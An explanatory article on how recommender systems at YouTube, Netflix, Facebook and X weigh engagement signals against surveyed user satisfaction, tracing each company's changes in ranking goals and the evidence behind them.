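# Engagement metrics and surveyed user satisfaction in recommender systems

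## What a recommender system optimizes and what a survey asks

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a particular person, and in what order. YouTube uses one for the videos on its home page, Netflix for its rows of films and series, and Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) for the posts in their feeds. Each service has far more items than anyone could look at. Most large platforms choose items mainly by predicting what the user will do, such as click, reply, share or keep watching.

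Records of behaviour are easy to collect in large numbers, but they are only an indirect sign of what people think of the things they see. Several companies have therefore asked users directly, in short surveys, and found that the answers do not always match the clicks. Researchers inside and outside the companies have since tried to establish how large the gap is, whether the survey answers are the better guide, and what a platform gains or loses by ranking on them. Clicks and survey answers can change what people see only through the ranking formula, so their effect depends on what that formula contains.

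### How a feed is put together

According to Meta, Facebook ranks posts in several steps. The system first gathers recent posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, leaving out any that break the rules. It then makes predictions about each post from thousands of signals, such as how often the user interacts with the friend who posted it or how many likes it already has. Facebook uses more than 100 models to make these predictions, which include the chance that the user will comment, how long she will watch a video, and whether she would call the post "worth your time" in a survey. The system combines the predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. Finally, it breaks up long runs of posts from the same page or group and mixes in recommended posts and advertisements.

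That one number is the ranking score, and its core is usually a weighted sum. For a user u and an item i:

score(u, i) = w_click · p_click(u, i) + w_like · p_like(u, i) + w_reply · p_reply(u, i) + …

Each p is a predicted probability (or a predicted amount, such as seconds of viewing) and each w is a weight. The models learn the probabilities from past behaviour. The company can check the predicted chance of a reply against data on replies, but those data can't determine how much a reply should count. Someone at the company has to choose the weights, or at least the goal they should serve.

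Companies seldom publish their weights. Twitter did so in 2023, and Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* that no major social media platform had done it before. Twitter had to publish the weights separately from its code because it changed them too often to keep them there. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the tweet's author answered 75 times as much.

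X published a fuller version of its ranking algorithm in August 2026. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported that it included the parameters that weigh the signals. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gave the weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report to moderators. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, describes how the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, makes about sixty predictions for each, and puts 35 posts in the feed.

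JOPR explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability that this particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports the post has already collected. The weights of 0.5 for a like and -234 for a report therefore don't mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as people assumed. Suppose a hypothetical viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The like and the reply each add 0.05 to the score, and the report subtracts about 0.023. Because reports are so rare, they need a huge weight to matter, so a large weight does not by itself mean that the company cares a great deal about an action.

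The August figures are also out of date. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, reported that the weight on "not interested" went from about −43 in August to −47.5 in late September and −55.7 by early December. By then, he reported, the weight on a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708.

### Engagement, retention, quality and surveys

Much of the vocabulary for what platforms measure comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper grew out of a day-long workshop of 18 people representing seven major platforms, along with former employees of an eighth and several academics. This makes it unusually well informed, but some of its claims rest on what unnamed participants reported about unnamed platforms, which outsiders cannot check.

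Engagement is an action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, replying, sharing, or spending time watching. It includes negative reactions such as downvotes. Retention is whether users choose to come back, which platforms track by counting daily active users or sessions. Retention describes the user rather than any item, and it can be low even when engagement is high, since someone can click on many items one day and not open the app the next.

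A quality score is a rating of an item that is the same for every user, unlike the predicted chance of a click. Examples include scores for clickbait, toxicity and spam. These scores can come from paid raters, a classifier trained on human labels, or fixed rules.

Surveys are either item-level or user-level. An item-level survey is a question about one item, such as whether a post was worth the user's time or how many stars a video deserves. A user-level survey concerns the person's overall experience or attitudes, such as satisfaction with the platform, encounters with bullying in the past week, or general well-being. Some platforms ask users at the start of a session about their previous one, and Cunningham and colleagues count this as user-level because the question is not tied to any one item.

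Item-level surveys are easy to confuse with buttons such as "show less" because platforms have used nearly the same words for both. The button is always there, and pressing it changes the feed. A survey typically goes to a small random sample of users and items, so the data are sparse. A small fraction of users produces most of the engagement on a platform, so a log of likes overrepresents the people who like things often. Random survey invitations avoid this bias, although answers still come only from people willing to give them. A platform that wants a value for every user and item must then use a survey-response model to predict the missing answers from the few it has.

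### Four things that "maximize" can mean

Critics and defenders of social media argue about whether platforms "maximize engagement". Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue a metric.

| Level | What it governs | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Goals of a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking content |
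| Holdback objective | A team's goals over 6 to 12 months, judged against a holdout (a random group of users who do not get the new features) | Change in active users, impressions or quality |
| Launch objective | Whether to release one feature, after a test of one or two weeks | Change in clicks, impressions or quality |
| Value function objective | The order of items in one person's feed | Predicted click, predicted quality |

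A company can consistently use different metrics for its topline goal, its launch decisions and its ranking score. It might aim above all for daily active users, decide on launches by clicks because a two-week test is too short to see many people stop using the product, and order the feed by a sum of predicted likes, replies and viewing time. Saying that this company "maximizes engagement" would accurately describe its ranking score but not its topline goal.

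The levels are also more loosely connected than one might expect. A company that wants retention needs to know which weights in the ranking score produce the most of it, but Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find out. Experiments can identify those weights in principle, but they have to be large and long, so a company can test only a small part of the space of possible weights. Records of ordinary use give more precise estimates, but these are probably biased. For example, people who reply a lot may come back more often because they are sociable, in which case giving replies more weight might not make other people come back more often.

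Saying that a platform "uses surveys" does not explain how they affect its recommendations. The platform may predict users' survey answers and give those predictions a weight in the ranking score, where they move items up or down for every user. Or the company may run a satisfaction questionnaire alongside a launch test and look briefly at the result before it decides, in which case the ranking formula can still depend entirely on clicks and time spent.

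### Two videos with invented numbers

Suppose a system has to place one of two videos at the top of a page, and its predictions are perfectly accurate. All the figures are invented.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a click | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Expected minutes watched after a click | 4 | 5 |
| Probability that a viewer would rate it highly | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Expected minutes per showing | 0.40 | 0.30 |
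| Expected minutes rated highly, per showing | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The fourth row is the click probability times the minutes watched. The fifth row multiplies that by the chance of a high rating. This assumes, for simplicity, that people who rate a video highly watch it for as long as people who don't. The fifth row resembles what YouTube calls valued watch time, the time spent on videos that viewers give four or five stars out of five.

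Video A scores higher than Video B on clicks (0.10 to 0.06) and minutes (0.40 to 0.30), so it would rank first whether the system counted clicks or viewing time. Video B scores higher only on ratings, by two to one. If the system shows each video to 1,000 users, A gets 100 viewers, 30 of whom would rate it highly, and B gets 60 viewers, 48 of whom would.

A platform can combine the two rows. For example, its ranking score could be expected minutes plus λ times expected minutes rated highly, where λ is the weight on the survey-based term. A then scores 0.40 + 0.12λ and B scores 0.30 + 0.24λ. The scores are equal when λ is 0.10/0.12, or about 0.83, and B ranks above A only when λ is larger than that. At smaller weights, the survey doesn't change the order of these two videos. A company can therefore truthfully say that its ranking uses survey answers even when their weight is too small to change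 what most people see.

The choice between A and B depends on which quantity the system should increase. Better prediction would not help, because the predictions in the example are all correct.

### Why the click and the answer can disagree

The case for Video A relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that what a person does is evidence of what she wants, so if she picks one thing when she could have had another, she prefers it. Her stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. Meta relies on revealed preference when it treats sharing a post as a sign that the user found it valuable, though it adds that no single prediction is a perfect gauge. But Meta doesn't treat every action as approval. A predicted angry reaction moves a post down the Facebook feed, even though clicking the angry face is as much a choice as clicking "like".

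Impulse is one reason to doubt the assumption, because people can look at things they don't want to see more of. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that systems that give weight to merely pausing on a post amplify material that people "can't help rubbernecking" but would never choose to share. The 2023 Twitter formula appeared to give pausing no weight, which he counted in its favor. X's August 2026 code, on JOPR's reading, does give pausing a small weight for each predicted second. If impulse explains the gap between A and B, A's extra clicks are a poor guide to what its viewers want, and the ratings are a better one.

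But the survey can also be at fault. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found that users answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger other people. Survey researchers have long used the indirect question because people are reluctant to admit things about themselves. Several participants also said that it is hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. Most things meet a standard as low as "worth your time". One YouTube survey dealt with this by using a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with nearly all of its options positive. People may also give answers that flatter them. If Video B is a documentary about glaciers and Video A shows a man falling off a trampoline, some of B's high ratings may come from viewers who overestimate how much they enjoyed it.

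Engagement metrics and surveys can also both be sound and still differ, because they measure different things. Users decide whether to click on a video from its title and picture, but they rate it after watching. Someone who likes a photograph of a singer at an awards ceremony may be responding to the singer, the ceremony or the dress, and only a further question would show which. The largest difference of this kind is between judging one item in the moment and judging the experience as a whole. A 2023 YouTube survey that Cunningham and colleagues reproduce invited users to tick problems with their home page that day. One option was "Too few videos from new topics/channels", a problem no single video can have. Someone might honestly give four stars to each of forty short videos and still think the evening was a waste.

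These explanations call for different responses. If people click on impulse, the platform has a reason to put less weight on behaviour. It has a reason to put less weight on the answers if the survey is flattering or badly worded. When the click and the answer concern different things, there is no error to correct, and the platform has to decide which to serve. A disagreement between behaviour and survey answers does not by itself show which explanation applies.

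Neither clicks nor survey answers can therefore define what people want, because people can regret an hour of viewing and can misreport their own preferences. Retention also measures behaviour, and people come back out of habit as well as satisfaction, so it isn't a neutral way to decide between the two, though companies often treat it as one.

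## YouTube and Netflix on viewing time and viewers' ratings

YouTube and Netflix both found that people's viewing did not match their ratings, and they responded in partly opposite ways. YouTube first used clicks, then viewing time, and later added surveys because its engineers thought viewing time was an incomplete measure. Netflix initially relied on its members' star ratings but came to rely on them less because it thought viewing was the better guide.

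Almost all the evidence about these decisions comes from the companies themselves, in blog posts, interviews, one long paper and some court testimony. The companies seldom give effect sizes or ranking weights, and they had audiences to please, including advertisers, investors and people who make videos for a living. A published experiment deserves more trust than an engineer's recollection or a news story with unnamed sources, but the two companies have published very few.

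### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

When YouTube began building its recommendation system in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity on one big "Trending" page. Few people watched those videos, and most viewing came from searches and shared links. Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, gave this account in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021).

Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011. He told Business Insider in 2015 that his team at the time cared most about views and had set its software to maximize clicks. Views surged, but users often moved quickly from one video to the next. A viewer looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the punch. If she tried several such videos before finding the fight, the system counted each of those clicks as a success.

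In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to propose a different goal. The email began "All other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time", according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a blog post that draws on John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*.

YouTube announced the change on 12 March 2012 in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*. From the following week, it would choose recommendations mainly by time watched, though it would still consider clicks. It compared ranking by clicks to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to the channel. Goodrow later dated the switch to 15 March, a few days earlier than the announcement implies, and said that daily views immediately fell by about 20%. He repeated the 20% figure in YouTube's 2021 post, but gave no data either time.

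In August 2012 YouTube told video makers that it now favored videos that increased the total time a viewer would spend on the site, including time spent on whatever she watched next. It took more viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and noted that more viewing would give its partners more chances to earn revenue. People who watch for longer see more advertisements, as Business Insider explained, so YouTube also had a commercial reason for the change. Later that year YouTube began to rank search results by viewing time too.

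The figures from 2012 conflict. YouTube wrote that total viewing time had risen immediately, without saying by how much. According to Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*, views and total time on the site had been falling since January, while the average time per video had grown by a third, from 2.96 minutes to 3.95. Business Insider, citing Adweek, reported a fourfold rise within a year, from one minute to four. If views fell by 20% and minutes per video rose by a third, total viewing would have gone up by about 7%. With slightly different numbers it would have gone down, so it is unclear from these reports whether people watched more.

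The effect on retention is even less certain. Cunningham and colleagues credit the switch with a long-term increase in retention, but no public data supports this. They cite Goodrow's 2021 post, which doesn't mention retention. The closest he came was in the Business Insider interview, where he said only that just as many people were visiting the site after the switch as before.

YouTube later made viewing time a company-wide goal. In 2013 it set what it called a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of one billion hours a day by the end of 2016, as Dinzeo reported in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (2026). Goodrow celebrated the milestone in *You know what's cool?* (2017). The total measures how much people watched, but it doesn't measure whether they were glad they spent the time, or how much of the growth came from the ranking, since a site's hours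 also grow when more people use it.

### YouTube asks viewers what they thought

Goodrow has used an example from television to explain why YouTube began asking viewers for their opinions. In an interview with Lex Fridman (AI Podcast, *YouTube Algorithm Basics*), he agreed that the time someone spends on a video has something to do with its value to her. But he also described flicking through channels late at night. If asked the next day whether he was glad he had watched, he would have said he wished he had gone to bed or read a book, which his viewing time would not show.

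Reuters reported in late November 2017, in a story carried by Arab News, that YouTube had been using survey answers since January to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had recently watched, and had been promoting those videos. Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, said the idea came to him after he watched a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and realized that YouTube had no data on how much he had liked it. He worried that many people thought the hours they spent each night on sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials were a waste.

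YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version of the survey asked people to rate a video from the past week on a five-point scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". YouTube added the answers as an input to its recommendation system and put less emphasis on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which people pressed for varying reasons. But Reuters reported that the company's chief goal was still to maximize viewing time. Reuters named the engineers, who spoke on the record, but it did not report whether satisfaction rose, whether viewing fell, or how many of the people surveyed replied.

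YouTube has also given another date for the change. In Bergen and Shaw's Bloomberg article *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (2019), a spokeswoman said that the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. She may have meant a broader change that began before the survey feature, or an earlier stage of the same work. These accounts place YouTube's turn to satisfaction in 2016 or at the start of 2017.

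Bergen and Shaw reported that YouTube had introduced two internal metrics in the previous two years. One was the total time people spent on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other was "quality watch time", which was supposed to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones. According to people familiar with the plans, the two metrics affected recommendations, search results, advertising and payments to video makers. But the company had not yet decided how to calculate quality watch time. YouTube declined to comment on either metric, so the claim that they existed relies on unnamed sources.

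No public document connects quality watch time to the valued watch time that YouTube described in 2021, and the two may have measured different things. Valued watch time depends on what the viewer thinks of a video, while Bergen and Shaw described quality watch time as a metric that would also favor videos more acceptable to advertisers and the broader public.

Viewers' opinions and the public interest can conflict. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher whom Bergen and Shaw interviewed, pointed to Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy and whose five most recent videos had more than 30 likes for every dislike. Most viewers of such a channel already agree with it, so their ratings don't show what anyone else would think. Goodrow had acknowledged in 2017 that if someone rated a video about a faked moon landing among the best of her week, the satisfaction system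 would recommend it more widely. By 2021 YouTube was using separate quality scores from trained human evaluators to override both clicks and survey answers on such subjects.

### How valued watch time works

YouTube defines its survey metric, valued watch time, most fully in the 2021 post. It asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars. It then asks those who gave one or two stars why they rated the video so low, and those who gave four or five why they liked it, for example because it was inspirational or meaningful. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as valued watch time.

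YouTube predicts the missing ratings with a model trained on survey responses, and checks the predictions against real answers kept out of the training data. In January 2022 YouTube gave the same definition on its "How YouTube Works" page.

Suppose a viewer watches an hour of video and rates 20 minutes of it five stars, 25 minutes four, 10 minutes three and 5 minutes one. Her watch time is 60 minutes, and her valued watch time, which counts only videos rated four or five stars, is 45. It would still be 45 if she had given the three-star video one star or every four-star video five. The metric separates acceptable from unacceptable time, but it doesn't distinguish good from superb.

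How much valued watch time differs from plain watch time depends on how readily viewers give low ratings. If YouTube's viewers seldom give fewer than four stars, a problem that Cunningham and colleagues reported for five-point scales, nearly all watch time is valued watch time, and the two metrics will rank most videos in the same order. The question that Reuters reported in 2017 was stricter, since few people would call every video they saw "one of the best". YouTube has also used other wordings, so a viewer counted as "satisfied" in one year's data might not have been in another's.

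YouTube did not publish what percentage of viewing time receives four or five stars, or how much weight predicted ratings have in its ranking. It wrote that it has no fixed formula because the importance of each signal varies from person to person. For example, if someone shares every video she watches, including those she rates one or two stars, the system gives her shares little weight.

YouTube also uses surveys to decide which changes to launch. In the interview with Fridman, Goodrow said that before almost every change, the company runs an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and others keep the old one. One result it checks is whether people give more videos five stars. Goodrow did not say how often a drop in ratings had stopped a change that increased viewing.

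### What YouTube states now

YouTube still describes satisfaction as a main aim. Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025) quotes Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, as saying that the company wants to know both what viewers do and how they "feel about the time they're spending". He named likes, dislikes and survey responses as the evidence. In a February 2026 version of its help page, YouTube says the algorithm's goals are to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to maximize long-term viewer satisfaction.

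On that page, YouTube lists survey responses as a signal, after likes, shares and comments. It doesn't mention valued watch time there or explain how it would measure satisfaction over the long term.

The company defended its aims in court the same month, after a 20-year-old Californian sued YouTube and Meta over harm to her mental health. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned Goodrow about the billion-hour goal. Goodrow replied that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time" and that its purpose was to give people the most value, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*. Lanier told the jury that Goodrow's pay had risen with the company's share price.

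Goodrow spoke in the present tense, and his statement may be accurate for the system of 2026. It is hard to apply to the system of 2012, when YouTube told video makers that it was optimizing for longer viewing sessions. He could argue that time was then the best available measure of value, as he did when defending the billion-hour goal, but that would still mean the company was maximizing time. The jury later found that YouTube had designed its platform to hook young users, and YouTube appealed in July, as Scripps News reported in *YouTube joins appeal for verdict that faulted them for social media addiction* (2026). The verdict doesn't establish how much weight surveys have in the ranking.

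### Netflix gives up on predicting stars

When Netflix rented DVDs by mail, it couldn't see what members did with a disc, so a star rating was the main evidence that they had watched it. The company initially treated recommendation as the problem of predicting how many stars, from one to five, a person would give a film after seeing it. It held a public competition, the Netflix Prize, to improve those predictions.

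Streaming let Netflix record what each member played, when, on which device and for how long, and which recommendations the member passed over. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who both worked at Netflix, wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) that this experience had taught the company "much better ways" to help people find videos than favoring those with high predicted ratings. Their paper is the most detailed document from either Netflix or YouTube on this subject, because it explains how Netflix decides that one algorithm is better than another.

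Retention is Netflix's main target. When Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote, the company's revenue came entirely from monthly fees and members could easily cancel, so they argued that maximizing revenue was roughly the same as maximizing the value that members got. This argument is harder to make for an advertising business, which earns money from every extra hour of viewing whether or not the viewer is glad of it. Even for a subscription service, the argument assumes that people cancel when the service stops being worth the price, but some keep paying because they have forgotten the subscription or because one person in the household wants it.

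Netflix compares algorithms by randomly assigning members to different versions, usually for two to six months. It then checks whether members used the changed part of the product more, watched more in total, and kept their subscriptions. Retention barely changes in most of these tests. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculated that if half the members in a test stay subscribed, Netflix needs about two million people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points. So the company also relies on hours of viewing, which change more readily and which it had found correlate strongly with retention.

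Netflix treated viewing time as more than a stand-in for retention. When a test showed better retention without more viewing, Netflix usually assumed the result was due to chance and reran the test, and the gain usually disappeared. This practice is statistically sensible because the effects are so small, but it also makes it harder for a change to pass if it makes members happier and more loyal without watching more. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also acknowledged that counting hours gives long series far too much credit compared with films, since a series can run to 60 one-hour episodes.

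They also wrote that customers ask for as much choice as possible and comprehensive search tools, but that a few compelling choices work better. When shown two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*, people often preferred the one that included the original version of the series, but the list with more popular titles did better in an A/B test. In both cases, Netflix judged what worked better by its own measures of viewing and retention. The results therefore show that people are poor at predicting what will keep them watching, not that they misjudge a film they have just seen.

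### From stars to thumbs

Netflix replaced star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down in 2017. Todd Yellin, its vice president of product, told reporters about the change on 16 March, and it was complete by early April. Samuelson reported in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (2017) that thumbs had produced 200% more ratings than stars in a 2016 test with hundreds of thousands of members. Samuelson and several other outlets took the figure from Variety. All of these reports trace back to a single press briefing, where Netflix gave no fuller account of the test.

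Yellin's other reason was that members' ratings did not match their viewing. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Netflix's analysts had found little correlation between how members rated titles and what they watched. Yellin said Netflix had reduced the importance of ratings because it considered "the implicit signal of your behavior" a better guide. According to Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017), he contrasted the five stars a member might give a documentary about unrest with what people actually watch. Netflix did not publish the correlation or say how it calculated it.

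The test shows that people press thumbs more often than they award stars, which is useful for a company that wants more data. It doesn't show that thumbs measure enjoyment more accurately, or that members who had thumbs found better films or kept their subscriptions longer. Thumbs also record less detail than stars, because a member who thought a film was passable and one who thought it was the best of the year both press the same button.

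Ratings can be accurate even if they correlate weakly with viewing. A member might sincerely think a documentary was excellent and still want to watch a silly comedy after work. Her rating would then reflect her judgment of quality, while her viewing would also depend on her mood. Or she might have given the documentary five stars to flatter herself. In either case, Netflix's decision makes sense if the aim is to predict what she will play next.

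Goodrow and Yellin made almost the same observation, that people spend hours on things they don't rate highly. Goodrow concluded that YouTube needed to ask viewers for more feedback, while Yellin concluded that Netflix could rely on it less. Neither company has published evidence that could show which conclusion is right, such as data on whether Netflix members later regretted watching the comedies or wished they had watched more of the documentaries.

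### Volunteered ratings and sampled surveys

Netflix's star ratings and YouTube's survey both used a one-to-five scale, but Netflix members chose whether to rate and which titles to rate, while YouTube sends its survey to viewers who did not ask for it. Netflix's experience with stars is therefore weaker evidence against surveys than it first appears.

Suppose 1,000 people watch a film, of whom 200 love it and 800 find it ordinary. If 30% of the first group and 5% of the second rate it, the film gets 60 ratings from people who loved it and 40 from people who didn't. Someone judging by the ratings would think 60% of viewers loved the film, when only 20% did.

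Now suppose the company invites all 1,000, or a random sample of them, to answer a survey. People who loved the film are still more willing to reply, but the invitation prompts some of the others to reply too. If the company invites all 1,000 and the response rates are 20% and 10%, it gets 40 replies from people who loved the film and 80 from the others. A third of the replies then come from people who loved it, which still overstates their share, but by much less. Because the company knows whom it invited, it can also compare those who replied with those who didn't and correct for some of the difference.

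Random invitations also reach viewing that people otherwise have little reason to rate, such as a fourth forgettable clip at one in the morning. Goodrow and McFadden were worried about this kind of viewing. Sampling by user would still give too little weight to the heaviest viewers' time, whereas sampling by view would send those viewers more of the questions. Reuters' figure of nearly 10% of users does not show which method YouTube used.

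Viewers also volunteer feedback for reasons other than reporting enjoyment. Goodrow told Fridman about users who subscribed to a channel without wanting more of its videos, including one who just wanted to give its creator a "high five". Others use ratings to protest, as in December 2018, when viewers angry about YouTube's policies mass-disliked the company's own year-in-review video. Surveys are harder to manipulate because every member of an organized group can press a public button, but members can answer a survey only if the company sends them one. Even so, Bergen and Shaw reported that saboteurs had submitted negative survey answers and that devoted fans had given glowing ones.

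Random sampling doesn't make people more honest, so a member who gives a worthy documentary five stars to flatter herself may do the same in a survey. To find out how much of the disagreement between Netflix's star ratings and its viewing data came from flattery and how much from who chose to rate, the company would have had to survey a random sample of viewings and compare the answers with the stars. Netflix has not reported doing so. In 2017 Netflix was making thumbs the main way for members to rate a title, just after YouTube had reduced their importance because people used them so differently.

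### Netflix's rewards for long-term satisfaction

In a post on its technology blog, Netflix (2024) warned that optimizing a recommender too heavily for clicks can promote titles that work like clickbait and may harm long-term satisfaction. YouTube had learned much the same in 2011.

Netflix's alternative is a proxy reward, a number it calculates from what a member does after a recommendation and uses to train the system. Training makes recommendations that lead to high rewards more likely in similar circumstances. Netflix needs a proxy because the outcome it cares about takes a long time to appear. A member who cancels in June may have been unhappy with dozens of recommendations since March, and her cancellation does not show which ones contributed to her decision. Netflix therefore has to use the reward to assign some credit or blame to each recommendation.

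The simplest reward is one for a click and zero otherwise. Netflix tries to improve on this by considering many kinds of action and what each implies about satisfaction, and it calls the repeated adjustment of the reward formula "reward engineering". The reward can use information that did not exist when the system made the recommendation. For instance, when a member starts a series, the system can't know whether she will finish it. If Netflix sees a month later that she stopped after one episode, it can give the recommendation a lower reward than it would have received for the click alone.

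The post describes a method, and its general argument doesn't depend on trusting the company's results. But Netflix and YouTube mean different things by "satisfaction". YouTube's valued watch time is based on viewers' survey answers, though a model predicts most of those answers. Netflix infers satisfaction from what members do, which can include giving a thumbs up or down. If a member finishes every series she starts but would say in a survey that half of them wasted her time, a reward based on finishing series would lead the system to recommend more series like them.

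## Facebook and Twitter/X on reactions, time spent and what users said

Facebook began ranking posts partly on predicted survey answers in February 2016. Reuters reported that YouTube did the same about a year later. Facebook had found that people enjoy some posts without reacting to them, and react to others they would rather not have seen. In 2018 it changed its ranking to favor comments and other interactions, and used a survey to help decide how much each should count. Twitter, which became X in 2023, has published more of its ranking formula than Facebook has, but no public evidence shows that the formula ever included survey answers.

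In its own posts, Facebook explains what it asked users and when it changed the ranking, but gives almost no results. Most of the results come from internal documents, many of which Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021. These documents are more candid, but many are memos by individual analysts, whose conclusions were not necessarily the company's. For some decisions, the only account comes from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously.

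### Paid raters

In the first years after Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006, engineers decided by intuition how many points each type of update was worth. According to Time's *How a controversial feature grew into one of the most influential products*, a photo might be worth 5 points and joining a group 1, and the system multiplied the points by the number of friends involved. Facebook later replaced this system with software that learned from each user's likes, clicks and comments.

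Likes were an ambiguous sign of what users wanted to see. Karrie Karahalios, a researcher at the University of Illinois, interviewed 40 Facebook users in 2013, and many complained of too many baby photos. They said they liked friends' baby photos out of obligation, then immediately hid the posts, hoping Facebook would understand that they didn't want more. Facebook received both signals, although the like was meant for the friend.

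In August 2014 Facebook began paying 30 people in Knoxville, Tennessee, to evaluate their own feeds. By the time MarTech published *Facebook Is Using Humans To Improve News Feed Quality*, the panel had grown to 600 people across the United States. Each panelist spent four hours a day on a desktop computer, answered eight questions about every story and wrote a paragraph about how it made them feel. Time reported that by mid-2015 a typical panelist rated 60 stories a day on a scale of 1 to 5. Panelists also rearranged their feeds into the order they would have preferred, and Facebook compared this order with its own to calculate what it called a transposition score.

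Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, explained the panel with a comparison that Digital Trends reprinted. If you only watch people eat doughnuts, he said, you conclude that they love doughnuts and bring them more. Adam Mosseri, who managed the News Feed, was also concerned about posts that the system undervalued. *The rise of human centred data science at Facebook* (Carrigan, 2016) quotes a Slate interview in which he said there were posts that people "loved" and were excited about but didn't interact with.

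About 730 panelists rating 60 stories each would produce some 44,000 ratings a day, for a service that nearly a billion people used daily. That was enough to find faults in the ranking, but far too few to rank everyone's posts directly. Because the panelists were paid to think about each post, their ratings may describe what people want on reflection better than what they enjoy while casually scrolling. Facebook said the panel was representative of its US users. It extended the panel to other countries in late summer 2015, according to MarTech's *Facebook's Human News Feed Raters Are Now Working Worldwide*.

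In June 2015, partly in response to this kind of feedback from users, Facebook began to count the time people spent reading a post. This helped with posts that people read carefully but had no reason to like, such as news of a death.

### Survey answers enter the ranking

Facebook also surveyed ordinary users. *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, 2015) explains that some surveys showed people two stories and asked which they would rather see. If people picked the story the system had ranked lower, Facebook knew its ranking needed work.

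Facebook's survey comparisons showed that hoaxes attracted many comments and reshares, although people said they would rather see something else. From December 2015, Facebook could demote a viral post if a significant number of people preferred other posts to it. It did not demote viral posts that people preferred. Because the penalty depended on survey responses about the post, it resembled a quality score more than a prediction of one user's taste.

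Facebook was asking tens of thousands of people a day to rate stories from one to five stars for how much they had wanted to see them, and in February 2016 it started to predict individual users' answers. Zhang and Chen (2016) wrote in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* that the ranking now combined the probability that someone would want a story near the top of her feed with the probability that she would like, click, comment on or share it. People had reported a better experience when they were likely both to want the top stories and to engage with them. Zhang and Chen warned publishers that they might lose traffic if people clicked on their stories more than they wanted to see them.

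In August that year Facebook added another prediction, of whether a user would find a story informative. According to Poynter (2016), it was based on ratings from one to five by Facebook's panel. None of these official announcements gives the weight of the survey predictions, but they show that Facebook was using survey answers in its ranking well before its best-known change.

### Meaningful social interactions

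On 11 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would prioritize what friends and family shared and show less from publishers and brands (Fortune, *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’*, 2018). In the accompanying post, Mosseri wrote that the system would predict which posts people would want to discuss with friends. Facebook called the new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but thought that time would be more valuable to them.

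Facebook also had a reason that it did not advertise. Employees feared that users might eventually leave. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from internal documents that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. The public and private reasons were compatible. In an internal training video, an employee said the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

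MSI was a points system. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note from December 2017 that lists the point values for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five distinct words or word-like units, and a photo or video could also qualify a message or reshare. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on the two people's relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz give nearly the same list but report 5 or 30 points for replies to invitations. Facebook used the total to measure its success and ranked posts to maximize this interaction.

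Surveys helped set these values. Facebook had a little over a month to choose them, and it asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The answers suggested that people cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many put little value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

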